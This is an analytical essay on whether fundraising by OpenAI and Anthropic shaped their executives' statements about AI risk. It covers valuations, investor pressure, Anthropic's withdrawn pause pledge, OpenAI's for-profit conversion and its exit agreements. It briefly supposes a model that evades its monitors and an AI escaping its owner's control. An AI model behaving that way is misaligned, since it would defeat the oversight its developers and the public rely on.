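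Dividing a funding round's pre-money value by the previous round's post-money value shows how much investors' opinion of a company improved between the two. The calculation excludes the new cash and gives roughly the rise in the share price, though not exactly, because OpenAI and Anthropic also issue shares to staff. By this measure, OpenAI's shares rose about 1.7-fold between October 2024 and March 2025, and 2.4-fold in the following year. Anthropic's rose 2.8-fold between March and September 2025, another 1.9-fold by February 2026, and another 2.4-fold in the three and a half months to late May.

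Some of the money announced in these rounds had only been promised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon pledged would arrive only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed.

### Public statements before each round

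Altman and Amodei made their best-known statements about risk at very different distances from the next round.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Altman | AI will change the world less than people think | 9 months later |
| March 2024 | Altman | An escaping AI is a "theatrical risk" | 7 months later |
| September 2024 | Altman | "The Intelligence Age", an essay that leaves out extinction | 1 month later |
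| October 2024 | Amodei | "Machines of Loving Grace", on how well AI could turn out | 5 months later |
| June 2025 | Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* | 9 months later |
| January 2026 | Amodei | A long essay on the risks of AI | 1 month later |
| April 2026 | Altman | "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified" | 7 months later |
| September 2026 | Altman | Support for slowing the most advanced AI | 2 months later |

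The September 2024 essay fits the commercial explanation best. Altman published it just before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion, and the only downside he specified was change in labour markets, which he was cheerful about. On its own, this case makes the pattern look convincing.

Altman's remark of January 2024, made to corporate and political leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos, fits less well. It would have calmed people who were frightened of AI, but it also lowered expectations of the product. A founder seeking money at an enormous valuation would not normally tell potential investors that his technology will change the world less than they think. Reassurance about jobs and upheaval is more obviously useful with governments and employers, so if Altman was courting anybody at Davos, it was probably them.

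Amodei's two essays have opposite emphases. "Machines of Loving Grace" describes what AI could do for health, poverty and peace, and explains why he and Anthropic usually wrote about risk instead. He thought markets would deliver many of the benefits whatever he said, while the dangers were less certain and effort could change how likely they were. He also thought AI companies sounded like propagandists when they talked at length about benefits, so he presented risk as the more credible subject. His reasoning sounds sincere, but credibility also helps a company raise money.

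Fifteen months later he published the risk essay, and the following month Anthropic announced the $30 billion round at nearly twice its valuation of the previous September. The essay can hardly have ruined the sale, but it may not have had much chance to affect it, since large rounds take a long time to arrange. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI's $122 billion round had been in preparation for months, and an investor who agreed a price in December may not renegotiate because of an essay published in January.

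If each round's run-up is the month in the table plus the five months before it, OpenAI's run-ups fill 23 of the 35 months from January 2024 to November 2026. A statement made at a random time in that period therefore had about a two-in-three chance of falling in a run-up. Only one of Altman's four milder statements, "The Intelligence Age", did. This is at most weak evidence against the commercial explanation, because chance alone would produce one or none out of four about 12% of the time.

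The length of the run-up is also a guess. A ten-month run-up covers all four milder statements, but also 33 of the 35 months. For Anthropic, even a six-month run-up is useless because it covers every month from October 2024 to May 2026, including those of both essays. Companies also arrange for employees to sell shares to investors between rounds, and those sales need willing buyers too. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic was arranging such a sale in March 2026.

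AI executives do not always go quiet about danger before they ask for money. Amodei wrote about it at length a month before what was then Anthropic's largest funding round.

The documents the companies address directly to investors are more uniform. OpenAI's announcement of the $122 billion contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "risk", and ends with a call to build. Anthropic's two announcements of 2026 mention safety, once as something an investor admired and once as research the money would fund, but they don't warn of catastrophe. Amodei put his warnings in essays under his own name. Investors could read those too, so the separation would not hide his views from them, but it does keep an alarming subject out of the sales pitch.

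### Investors who complained

Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, made the most explicit complaint about messaging. In early 2026 he told the No Priors podcast that very well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a story about the end of the world. TechSpot quotes him as saying that when 90% of the messaging is about doom, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful.

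Huang named nobody, although TechSpot thought his passage about companies that ask governments for more regulation referred to Amodei. He may have used "investments" to mean venture capital, or to mean ordinary companies' spending on AI, which ultimately pays for Nvidia's chips.

If Huang thought alarming talk was scaring investors off, Nvidia's own investments were evidence against his claim. In November 2025, about two months before the podcast, Anthropic (2025), the most outspoken of the large AI developers on risk, announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it. Part of that money arrived with the February 2026 round, after both the podcast and Amodei's risk essay. The same month, Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI.

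Nvidia is an unusual investor because it profits when the companies it backs buy its chips. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, Huang was asked whether these arrangements were circular and joked that "we put in one, and a hundred comes back in", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He therefore has less to fear from nervous investors than from rules that slow data centre construction or restrict exports.

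Huang did try to influence policy in a July interview with Axios (2026). He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", asked policymakers to consult more than one or two chief executives, and suggested that some companies wanted regulation that would favour them. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist. Huang had said similar things long before Nvidia owned a stake in Anthropic, telling a journalist in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

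Investors put more direct pressure on Anthropic in March 2026, but over a different subject, its dispute with the US Defense Department. The department wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department moved to declare it a supply-chain risk. That label could have forced military contractors to stop using Claude and damaged Anthropic's sales to other businesses.

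Seven people spoke to Reuters about talks between Anthropic and its backers. Investors assured the company of their support and asked for a solution. The venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted Anthropic's executives and other investors, and some backers approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Some backers told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

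Investors do lobby an AI chief executive about his public manner when they think it endangers sales. The commercial explanation depends on this kind of pressure, and the reporting on it is good. But the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, which are deliberate uses of AI, and none of the investors quoted asked Amodei to say less about loss of control.

Anthropic's investors also disagreed with one another about its dispute with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. They were mostly small holders among some 270, and Mathews noted that the largest would matter more. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that Anthropic had aired the matter in public, and Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with its position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a net gain and said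 Amodei had done the right thing even if it was not. The military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

Anthropic's largest investors said little about its dispute with the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with the defence secretary. One investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to keep quiet, so their silence is not a reliable sign of disapproval.

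Some of the investors who spoke to Reuters also recognised that Amodei could not simply give in, because employees and consumers had rallied behind him. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. Farrell and Gibbons's model of a speaker with several listeners fits this case well, because a concession that pleased the Pentagon and the nervous investors would have driven away Anthropic's staff and users, which would have hurt the investors too.

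When asked at Nvidia's technology conference in mid-March how Anthropic could have handled the dispute better, Huang answered, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). This is milder than his podcast complaint and closer to ordinary advice about tone.

In May the same backers paid far more for Anthropic's shares. ICONIQ co-led the $65 billion round, Lightspeed took part, and Amazon supplied $5 billion it had already promised. Run-rate revenue had risen from $14 billion in February to $47 billion, which would have offset much of any concern investors had about the company's strained relations with the Pentagon.

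### Gulf money and the dropped pause pledge

A memo from Amodei to staff, leaked in July 2025, is a clearer case of capital changing what Anthropic was prepared to do. In it, he said the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He was unhappy about this, but thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

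MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led the February 2026 round, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also invested. MGX invested again in May, after co-leading OpenAI's round in March.

In the memo, Amodei acknowledged compromising his principles because Anthropic needed capital. The same need could also have affected his public statements. But the memo was about whose money to take, and six months after it leaked he published his long essay on the dangers of AI, which did not stop Gulf investors from buying shares.

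In February 2026, the month of the $30 billion round, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development of a model if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It replaced the pledge with safety goals for itself and a promise to report publicly on risk at regular intervals. Anthropic argued that one developer's pause would do little good if others carried on, and might make the world less safe because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It also pointed out that the regulation it had once hoped for had not arrived.

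An investor has much better reason to object to such a pledge than to an essay, because a binding pause could leave $30 billion worth of computing idle while competitors moved ahead. If investors wanted anything softened, the pledge would come first. The closeness of the dates suggests a connection but does little to prove one. Anthropic's stated reason is also commercial in a way, since the fear of falling behind competitors is partly a fear of losing customers and funding to them. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, but they were fewer and the race was slower.

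The episode shows a weakness in judging companies by what their executives say. Amodei's warnings were as forceful in early 2026 as they had ever been, so counting them would have shown no softening in the weeks when Anthropic gave up its firmest promise to act on them.

### Whether alarm attracts investors

Many critics believe that commercial pressure encourages executives to talk about extinction, because such talk makes their products sound powerful and their shares valuable. In early 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported both that Amodei had raised $7.3 billion and that he gave a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity. If it did not, he said, things would go "really, really great". Scott Rosenberg, an Axios editor, noted that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia share a self-serving view that puts their own work at the centre of the universe.

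In Obsolete in December 2024, Garrison Lovely compared the specialist AI developers with the large technology companies to test whether fear of extinction made money. If it did, he reasoned, the large companies should have been spreading it, since they had gained a great deal from the AI boom. Nvidia's market value, for example, had grown about eightfold in two years.

Most leaders of large technology companies played down catastrophic risk or avoided the subject. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, thought AI much more likely to save people than to destroy them, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits without mentioning extinction. Asked about extinction on television, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation and avoided the question. Elon Musk was the only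 head of a large technology company to call AI an existential risk outright, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had privately asked Musk to tone down his warnings as early as 2014.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the claim that alarm helps start-ups. Microsoft and Amazon could pay for AI out of profits from existing businesses, and public fear could lead to regulation of all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such profits and had to persuade investors to value them for what they might build. Alarm could therefore help the smaller companies raise money even if it hurt the larger ones.

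A reader of Lovely's article objected that Altman's record was consistent with someone who had promoted extinction risk to win funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down as soon as that became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that some people might have exploited the fear, and thought OpenAI had gained the most from it, but he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015. He quoted an employee at a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and found the concern usually genuine. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he also insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt", Axios reported.

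An executive's sincere fear of AI can still help a company sell shares. An investor told Mathews about a dinner with Amodei in 2023, while Anthropic was raising $750 million. The investor said that Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the risks of AI and that his fear was plain to see. The scene stayed with the investor, who thought that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. This is one anonymous person's memory of a dinner three years earlier, and Mathews does not report that Amodei's fear decided the investment. But it suggests that a warning could have reassured an investor by making Amodei look like someone who would build a trustworthy product.

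In Anthropic's February 2026 funding announcement, Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, the Singaporean state fund that co-led the round, praised the company for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale" and said he expected this to drive its long-term success. Investors routinely flatter companies in such announcements, and safety was only one of three qualities he listed. Still, a fund that had just bought a large stake cited safety as a source of commercial success.

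Valuations are weaker evidence in the other direction. Anthropic's post-money valuation was about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February 2026 and about 21 times in May. OpenAI's was about 36 times in March, based on the $2 billion a month it was then taking in. Anthropic was growing much faster, which normally earns a company a higher multiple, so investors may have marked it down for something, perhaps its loud warnings or its fight with the Pentagon. The accounting difference that Dresser complained about also distorts the comparison, because it makes Anthropic's multiple look lower than it would under OpenAI's method.

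A warning of extinction should have little direct effect on what a purely financial investor will pay. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth V if humanity survives, the same money in government bonds will be worth B, and the chance of extinction is p. The expected values are (1 − p)V and (1 − p)B. The investor should prefer the share whenever V is greater than B, whether p is zero or 25%, the top of Amodei's range, because extinction would make the bonds worthless too. A very pessimistic investor might spend the money now instead. The warning also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, which may raise the investor's estimate of V.

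That reasoning applies only to the end of the world. An AI system that escaped its owner's control and did a few billion dollars' worth of damage would leave bonds intact but might bankrupt the company responsible, so a warning about such accidents ought to lower the price of its shares. Lenders should mind even more, because they earn only interest even if AI proves more powerful than expected. OpenAI had a credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks in March 2026, but this was less than 4% of what investors had just committed and OpenAI had not drawn on it, so the banks probably had little influence over what Altman said.

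In early 2026 Huang argued that frightening talk scared off investment. At the Goldman Sachs conference that September, he said the cybersecurity industry was stoking fear because it had products to launch, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" The second remark was about customers rather than investors, and fear of hackers does help sell them protection. But fear of a superintelligence helps the company building it sell shares only if investors expect governments to let the company continue.

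A call to slow down therefore tests investors' tolerance more than a prediction of doom does, because it could delay the products they are paying for. Altman backed Amodei's call in September 2026, while OpenAI was negotiating its next private round. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Two months later they settled on $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' offer. Altman's support for a slowdown did not drive the investors away, though it may have been one reason they would not go higher.

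## OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and the word "safely"

In October 2024 and March 2025, investors promised OpenAI money on the condition that it change its legal form. It completed the change in October 2025. A tax filing made public the following month showed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission, and critics connected the edit to the change in legal form. If they are right, the edit is unusually good evidence for the commercial explanation, because it links a specific change in wording to specific sums of money.

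### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash, plus free or discounted computing, and wrote that by 2019 its leaders expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI.

Donors were never going to supply that much. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board would control and which would pay investors a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. If a $10 million stake earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. It was not part of the first round, according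 to Fortune (2019), so its cap was presumably different.

OpenAI required investors to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a published set of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. It printed notices about this in large purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. Only board members who held no stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

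On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to replace this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose directors would weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but the corporation alone would control the business.

On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would still remove the profit caps. Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the new plan took him only partway to his goal of separating the company from the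 nonprofit.

The conversion closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. That stake was then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every member of the company's board, but nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on that board.

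### What investors wanted from the conversion

In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fortune (2024) suggested that OpenAI's structure and profit cap might already have deterred some investors.

A cap on profits matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, as Altman assumed in his warnings. An investor who believed him about superintelligence therefore had the most reason to want the cap removed. Ordinary shares are also easier to value and sell, and they make a stock-market listing much simpler. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, on the day the conversion closed, Altman told reporters a listing was "the most likely path", given how much capital OpenAI would need.

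Two investments in OpenAI depended on its conversion to a for-profit company. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not converted within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out payments of $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not converted by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances.

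So $20 billion of new investment and $6.6 billion of earlier investment depended on the conversion. OpenAI met SoftBank's deadline about two months early. On 26 December SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion it still owed, which brought the total, including other investors' contributions, to $41 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

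This is much firmer evidence of commercial pressure than a coincidence of dates, because the sums and deadlines are in writing. But the pressure was about how OpenAI would divide its profits. SoftBank described its condition as a recapitalisation of OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the order in which different parties get paid, and said nothing about who would control the company or how its executives should talk. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports, at second hand, Altman's statement that SoftBank stood by its commitment when OpenAI decided in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. At least one very large investor was apparently willing to accept a safety-minded nonprofit in charge as long as the profit caps were removed.

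### The edit to the mission statement

American charities briefly describe their mission in a yearly tax return, Form 990. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. OpenAI's description differs a great deal between its *Form 990* (2024), which covers 2023, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

| | Form covering 2023 | Form covering 2024 |
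|---|---|---|
| Aim | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Not mentioned |
| Deployment | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Not mentioned |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University management professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, noticed the change while reading the newer form. He thought it showed that the company now ranked profit above safe products. He acknowledged that the company still discussed safety on its website but thought it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentioned it. He blamed OpenAI's board for abandoning its safety mission and the two attorneys general for letting it happen.

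OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered him directly. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, presents OpenAI's explanation that it had "rephrased our mission" as a response. But that line comes from the December 2024 plan, published eleven months before the tax form became public, and describes a change made in 2019. The closest thing to a reply is OpenAI's general denial, in October 2024, that it was giving safety a lower priority.

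The history of the wording weakens Ebrahim's reading. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the forms for every year from 2016 to 2024 and found "safely" only in those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino is therefore wrong that every earlier form contained the word, though all of them mentioned "safe" AI technology somewhere. OpenAI added "safely" in the form for the year it launched ChatGPT, so becoming a consumer business did not by itself make the company avoid safety language.

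OpenAI had used the replacement sentence about benefiting "all of humanity" before. It appeared in the 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, where OpenAI then added that it would do this primarily by trying to build "safe AGI". By April 2025 the sentence was also in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which opposed the conversion, quoted it from there. The newer tax form therefore matches an existing legal document. Delaware's justice department also described the mission as including "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so the attorney general's office still considered safety part of the mission.

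The dates also make it hard to attribute the edit to the completed conversion, because the form covers 2024, when the conversion was only a plan. But OpenAI filed the form in late 2025, as the deal was closing, and someone preparing the company's documents for the deal may well have chosen the shorter sentence. In that case, the edit would still have a commercial cause.

The phrase about financial return is more revealing. Altman signed the form for 2023 on 13 November 2024, six weeks after OpenAI had accepted $6.6 billion that investors could reclaim if it failed to convert. A mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was by then hard to reconcile with the company's commitments. Dropping the phrase made OpenAI's tax form more accurate. OpenAI had faced this constraint before it changed the wording, and had been fairly open about it. In the December 2024 plan, it complained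 that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

The absence of "safely" could still matter in a dispute. A director who wants to delay a powerful model can argue that an unsafe system would not benefit humanity, but a colleague who wants to release it can cite the same sentence, since people benefit from useful products. Altman made a similar argument in a May 2025 letter to staff, calling ChatGPT's help with work and health one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfil the mission. Including "safely" would have given the cautious director stronger support. The OpenAI Foundation still used the wording without "safely" on its website in December 2026.

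### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California as well as its investors. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either could have gone to court to stop the conversion.

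Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the $6.6 billion funding round closed. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her first concern was to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the nonprofit's safety mission. In September 2025, during the review, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission".

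The two offices then put the promise in writing. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is a stricter duty than a public benefit corporation normally has. If a competitor were about to release a model and OpenAI's tests suggested that its own new model sometimes evades its monitors, OpenAI's directors could not weigh the sales lost by delaying the release against the danger, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could.

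The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can enforce this by requiring safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board. OpenAI also agreed to report publicly every year on progress towards its mission, make senior executives available to Bonta's office every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

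Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, had tried to stop the conversion. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), four members counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. This selection from their comparison shows why they held both views.

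| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None | Over safety and security, and appointing directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Charter promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
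| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

Altman had promoted two of the lost protections, the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, in written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction risk. OpenAI kept the Charter promise on paper but did not write it into the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that it is legally binding.

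The coalition also doubted that the nonprofit would use the powers it kept. When the conversion closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the agreement required only one of them to leave it within a year. A director who approves a release on the company's board may be reluctant to block it on the foundation's. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a CalMatters report published in San Jose Inside, also saw many ways the business could end up making the decisions.

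Ebrahim put this more strongly, writing that the foundation, with 26% of the shares, had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That confuses ownership with control, because the foundation appoints the whole board however few shares it has. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the foundation holding 26%, the other shareholders would have needed the votes of about nine-tenths of their own shares to remove a director against its wishes.

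The foundation's wealth is a better reason to worry. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave away about $41 million that year. A 1% fall in their value would cost it roughly 40 times as much as it gave. The foundation also has a right to more shares, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain feared that this condition would make the nonprofit favour speed. The law requires the Safety and Security Committee to ignore money, but the foundation it belongs to could lose billions if the committee halted a release.

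### What the conversion changed

The conversion removed the limit on investors' returns and ended the general rule that the mission came before profit. Investors' money depended on at least the first of these changes. The attorneys general then restored the rule for safety and security. OpenAI is now freer to pursue profit in most of its business than the company Altman described to the Senate in 2023. On safety, it answers to the two attorneys general under specific written terms, which may be easier to enforce than the general duties of a charity. Whether they enforce those terms matters a great deal, because former staff accuse OpenAI of breaking earlier safety promises.

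Its effect on what executives said is harder to find. OpenAI's announcements about its structure are a fairly good place to look, because the company wrote them all to justify raising more money. In the 2019 capped-profit announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, warned of "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator", which describes misalignment without using the word. They also wrote of malicious people subverting AI systems and of an economy out of control, and said OpenAI would merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing.

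The December 2024 plan refers to safety several times but describes no particular danger. Altman's letter of May 2025 mentions alignment research and promises that "as AI accelerates, our commitment to safety grows stronger". The main danger he concedes is that people will not use AI only for good, and he expects the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), which announced that the conversion was complete, includes "building safe and aligned systems" in the work ahead but also doesn't describe what might go wrong.

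The language softened in this one kind of document during the years when OpenAI's need for capital grew. But the 2019 announcement was also an appeal to investors, and OpenAI evidently did not think a warning about misaligned machines would ruin it. OpenAI described its early backers, who included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, as "mission-aligned". SoftBank and other later investors may have had less patience for such warnings, though neither of the known conditions on their money suggests it. Different people also wrote the later announcement. Sutskever, who helped write the 2019 one, was among the people at OpenAI most worried about superintelligence, and Altman and Taylor might have written a milder announcement in any year.

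The timing does little to support the commercial explanation. Altman called an escaping AI a "theatrical risk" in March 2024, about seven months before the first investment known to depend on the conversion. In November 2025, when the conversion was complete and a stock market listing was the likely next step, OpenAI published the post that called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic". The legal form cannot be the cause by itself, because Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and Amodei kept warning about catastrophic risk.

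For a year, two attorneys general who said they cared most about safety had the power to hold up the deal, which may have given Altman a reason to talk more about catastrophe. Yet he published *The Gentle Singularity* in the middle of their review. He may have judged that they did not want to hear about extinction. Their agreement with OpenAI covers the safety of AI and AGI in general terms, and the only people it singles out for protection are teenagers. Bonta said that his top priority was "protecting our kids". OpenAI could satisfy both offices by accepting duties and promising safe products, without alarming investors.

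Those duties probably do not cover public statements. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule putting the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission, and the agreement does not mention essays or interviews either. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but nothing in the agreement clearly stops Altman from considering them when he describes the model's dangers to the public.

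## What OpenAI's internal documents and former staff show

Dates alone cannot show whether Altman thinks about shareholders when he describes the dangers of AI. Contracts, memos and former colleagues' accounts are better evidence, and journalists obtained many of each from 2024 to 2026. They learned much more about what OpenAI let its staff say and what resources it gave its safety researchers than about how its executives chose their words.

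### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests once an employee has worked there long enough to earn it. Employees who leave normally keep their vested equity. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI let departing staff keep theirs only if they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that this ban lasted "for the rest of their lives". The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed.

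Piper obtained a separation letter, also quoted by the blogger Hasnain, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. Some had only a week, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Those who signed could still lose the equity if they then criticised OpenAI. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

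Under these terms, former staff had more money to lose by criticising OpenAI as its value rose. A hypothetical researcher who left with units worth $1 million would put that amount at risk by criticising the company, or $3 million if its valuation had since tripled. Each successful funding round therefore gave former staff a stronger reason to keep quiet, without any executive having to ask them. Because they could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was protecting their units.

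The threat affected at least some people who knew about OpenAI's work on loss of control. People familiar with the team that was supposed to make superintelligence controllable would speak to Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, only anonymously, because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. But one former employee wrote that the money had never affected any decision, and that confidentiality rules and the informal power of AI companies did more to discourage criticism.

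Altman responded on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity. Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Piper then published documents showing that Kwon had signed the separation letter and that Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the company that holds OpenAI's staff equity. Those papers included powers to take equity back. Chief executives sign many documents, so Altman's signature does not prove that he read the relevant passages, but it makes his claim harder to believe.

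OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. On 23 May it told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them. That exception probably applied mainly to senior people, who had the most bargaining power. Kwon apologised for the distress.

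Whistleblowers still complained to the SEC, the US securities regulator, that July. According to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), the whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive the rewards that the law offers whistleblowers. The letter also cites OpenAI's statement to other senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, though NDTV (2024) reported that the exception for mutual agreements remained.

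The exit agreements are strong evidence that OpenAI used money to discourage criticism, because the terms were in writing and executives had signed them. The terms covered criticism of any kind, not just warnings about loss of control. But they do not help explain Altman's change of tone. OpenAI had used them since 2019, so they were already in force when he signed the extinction statement in 2023. They also applied to people who left, and Altman stayed. They more likely silenced people who could have contradicted him when he became more reassuring.

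### The economists who left

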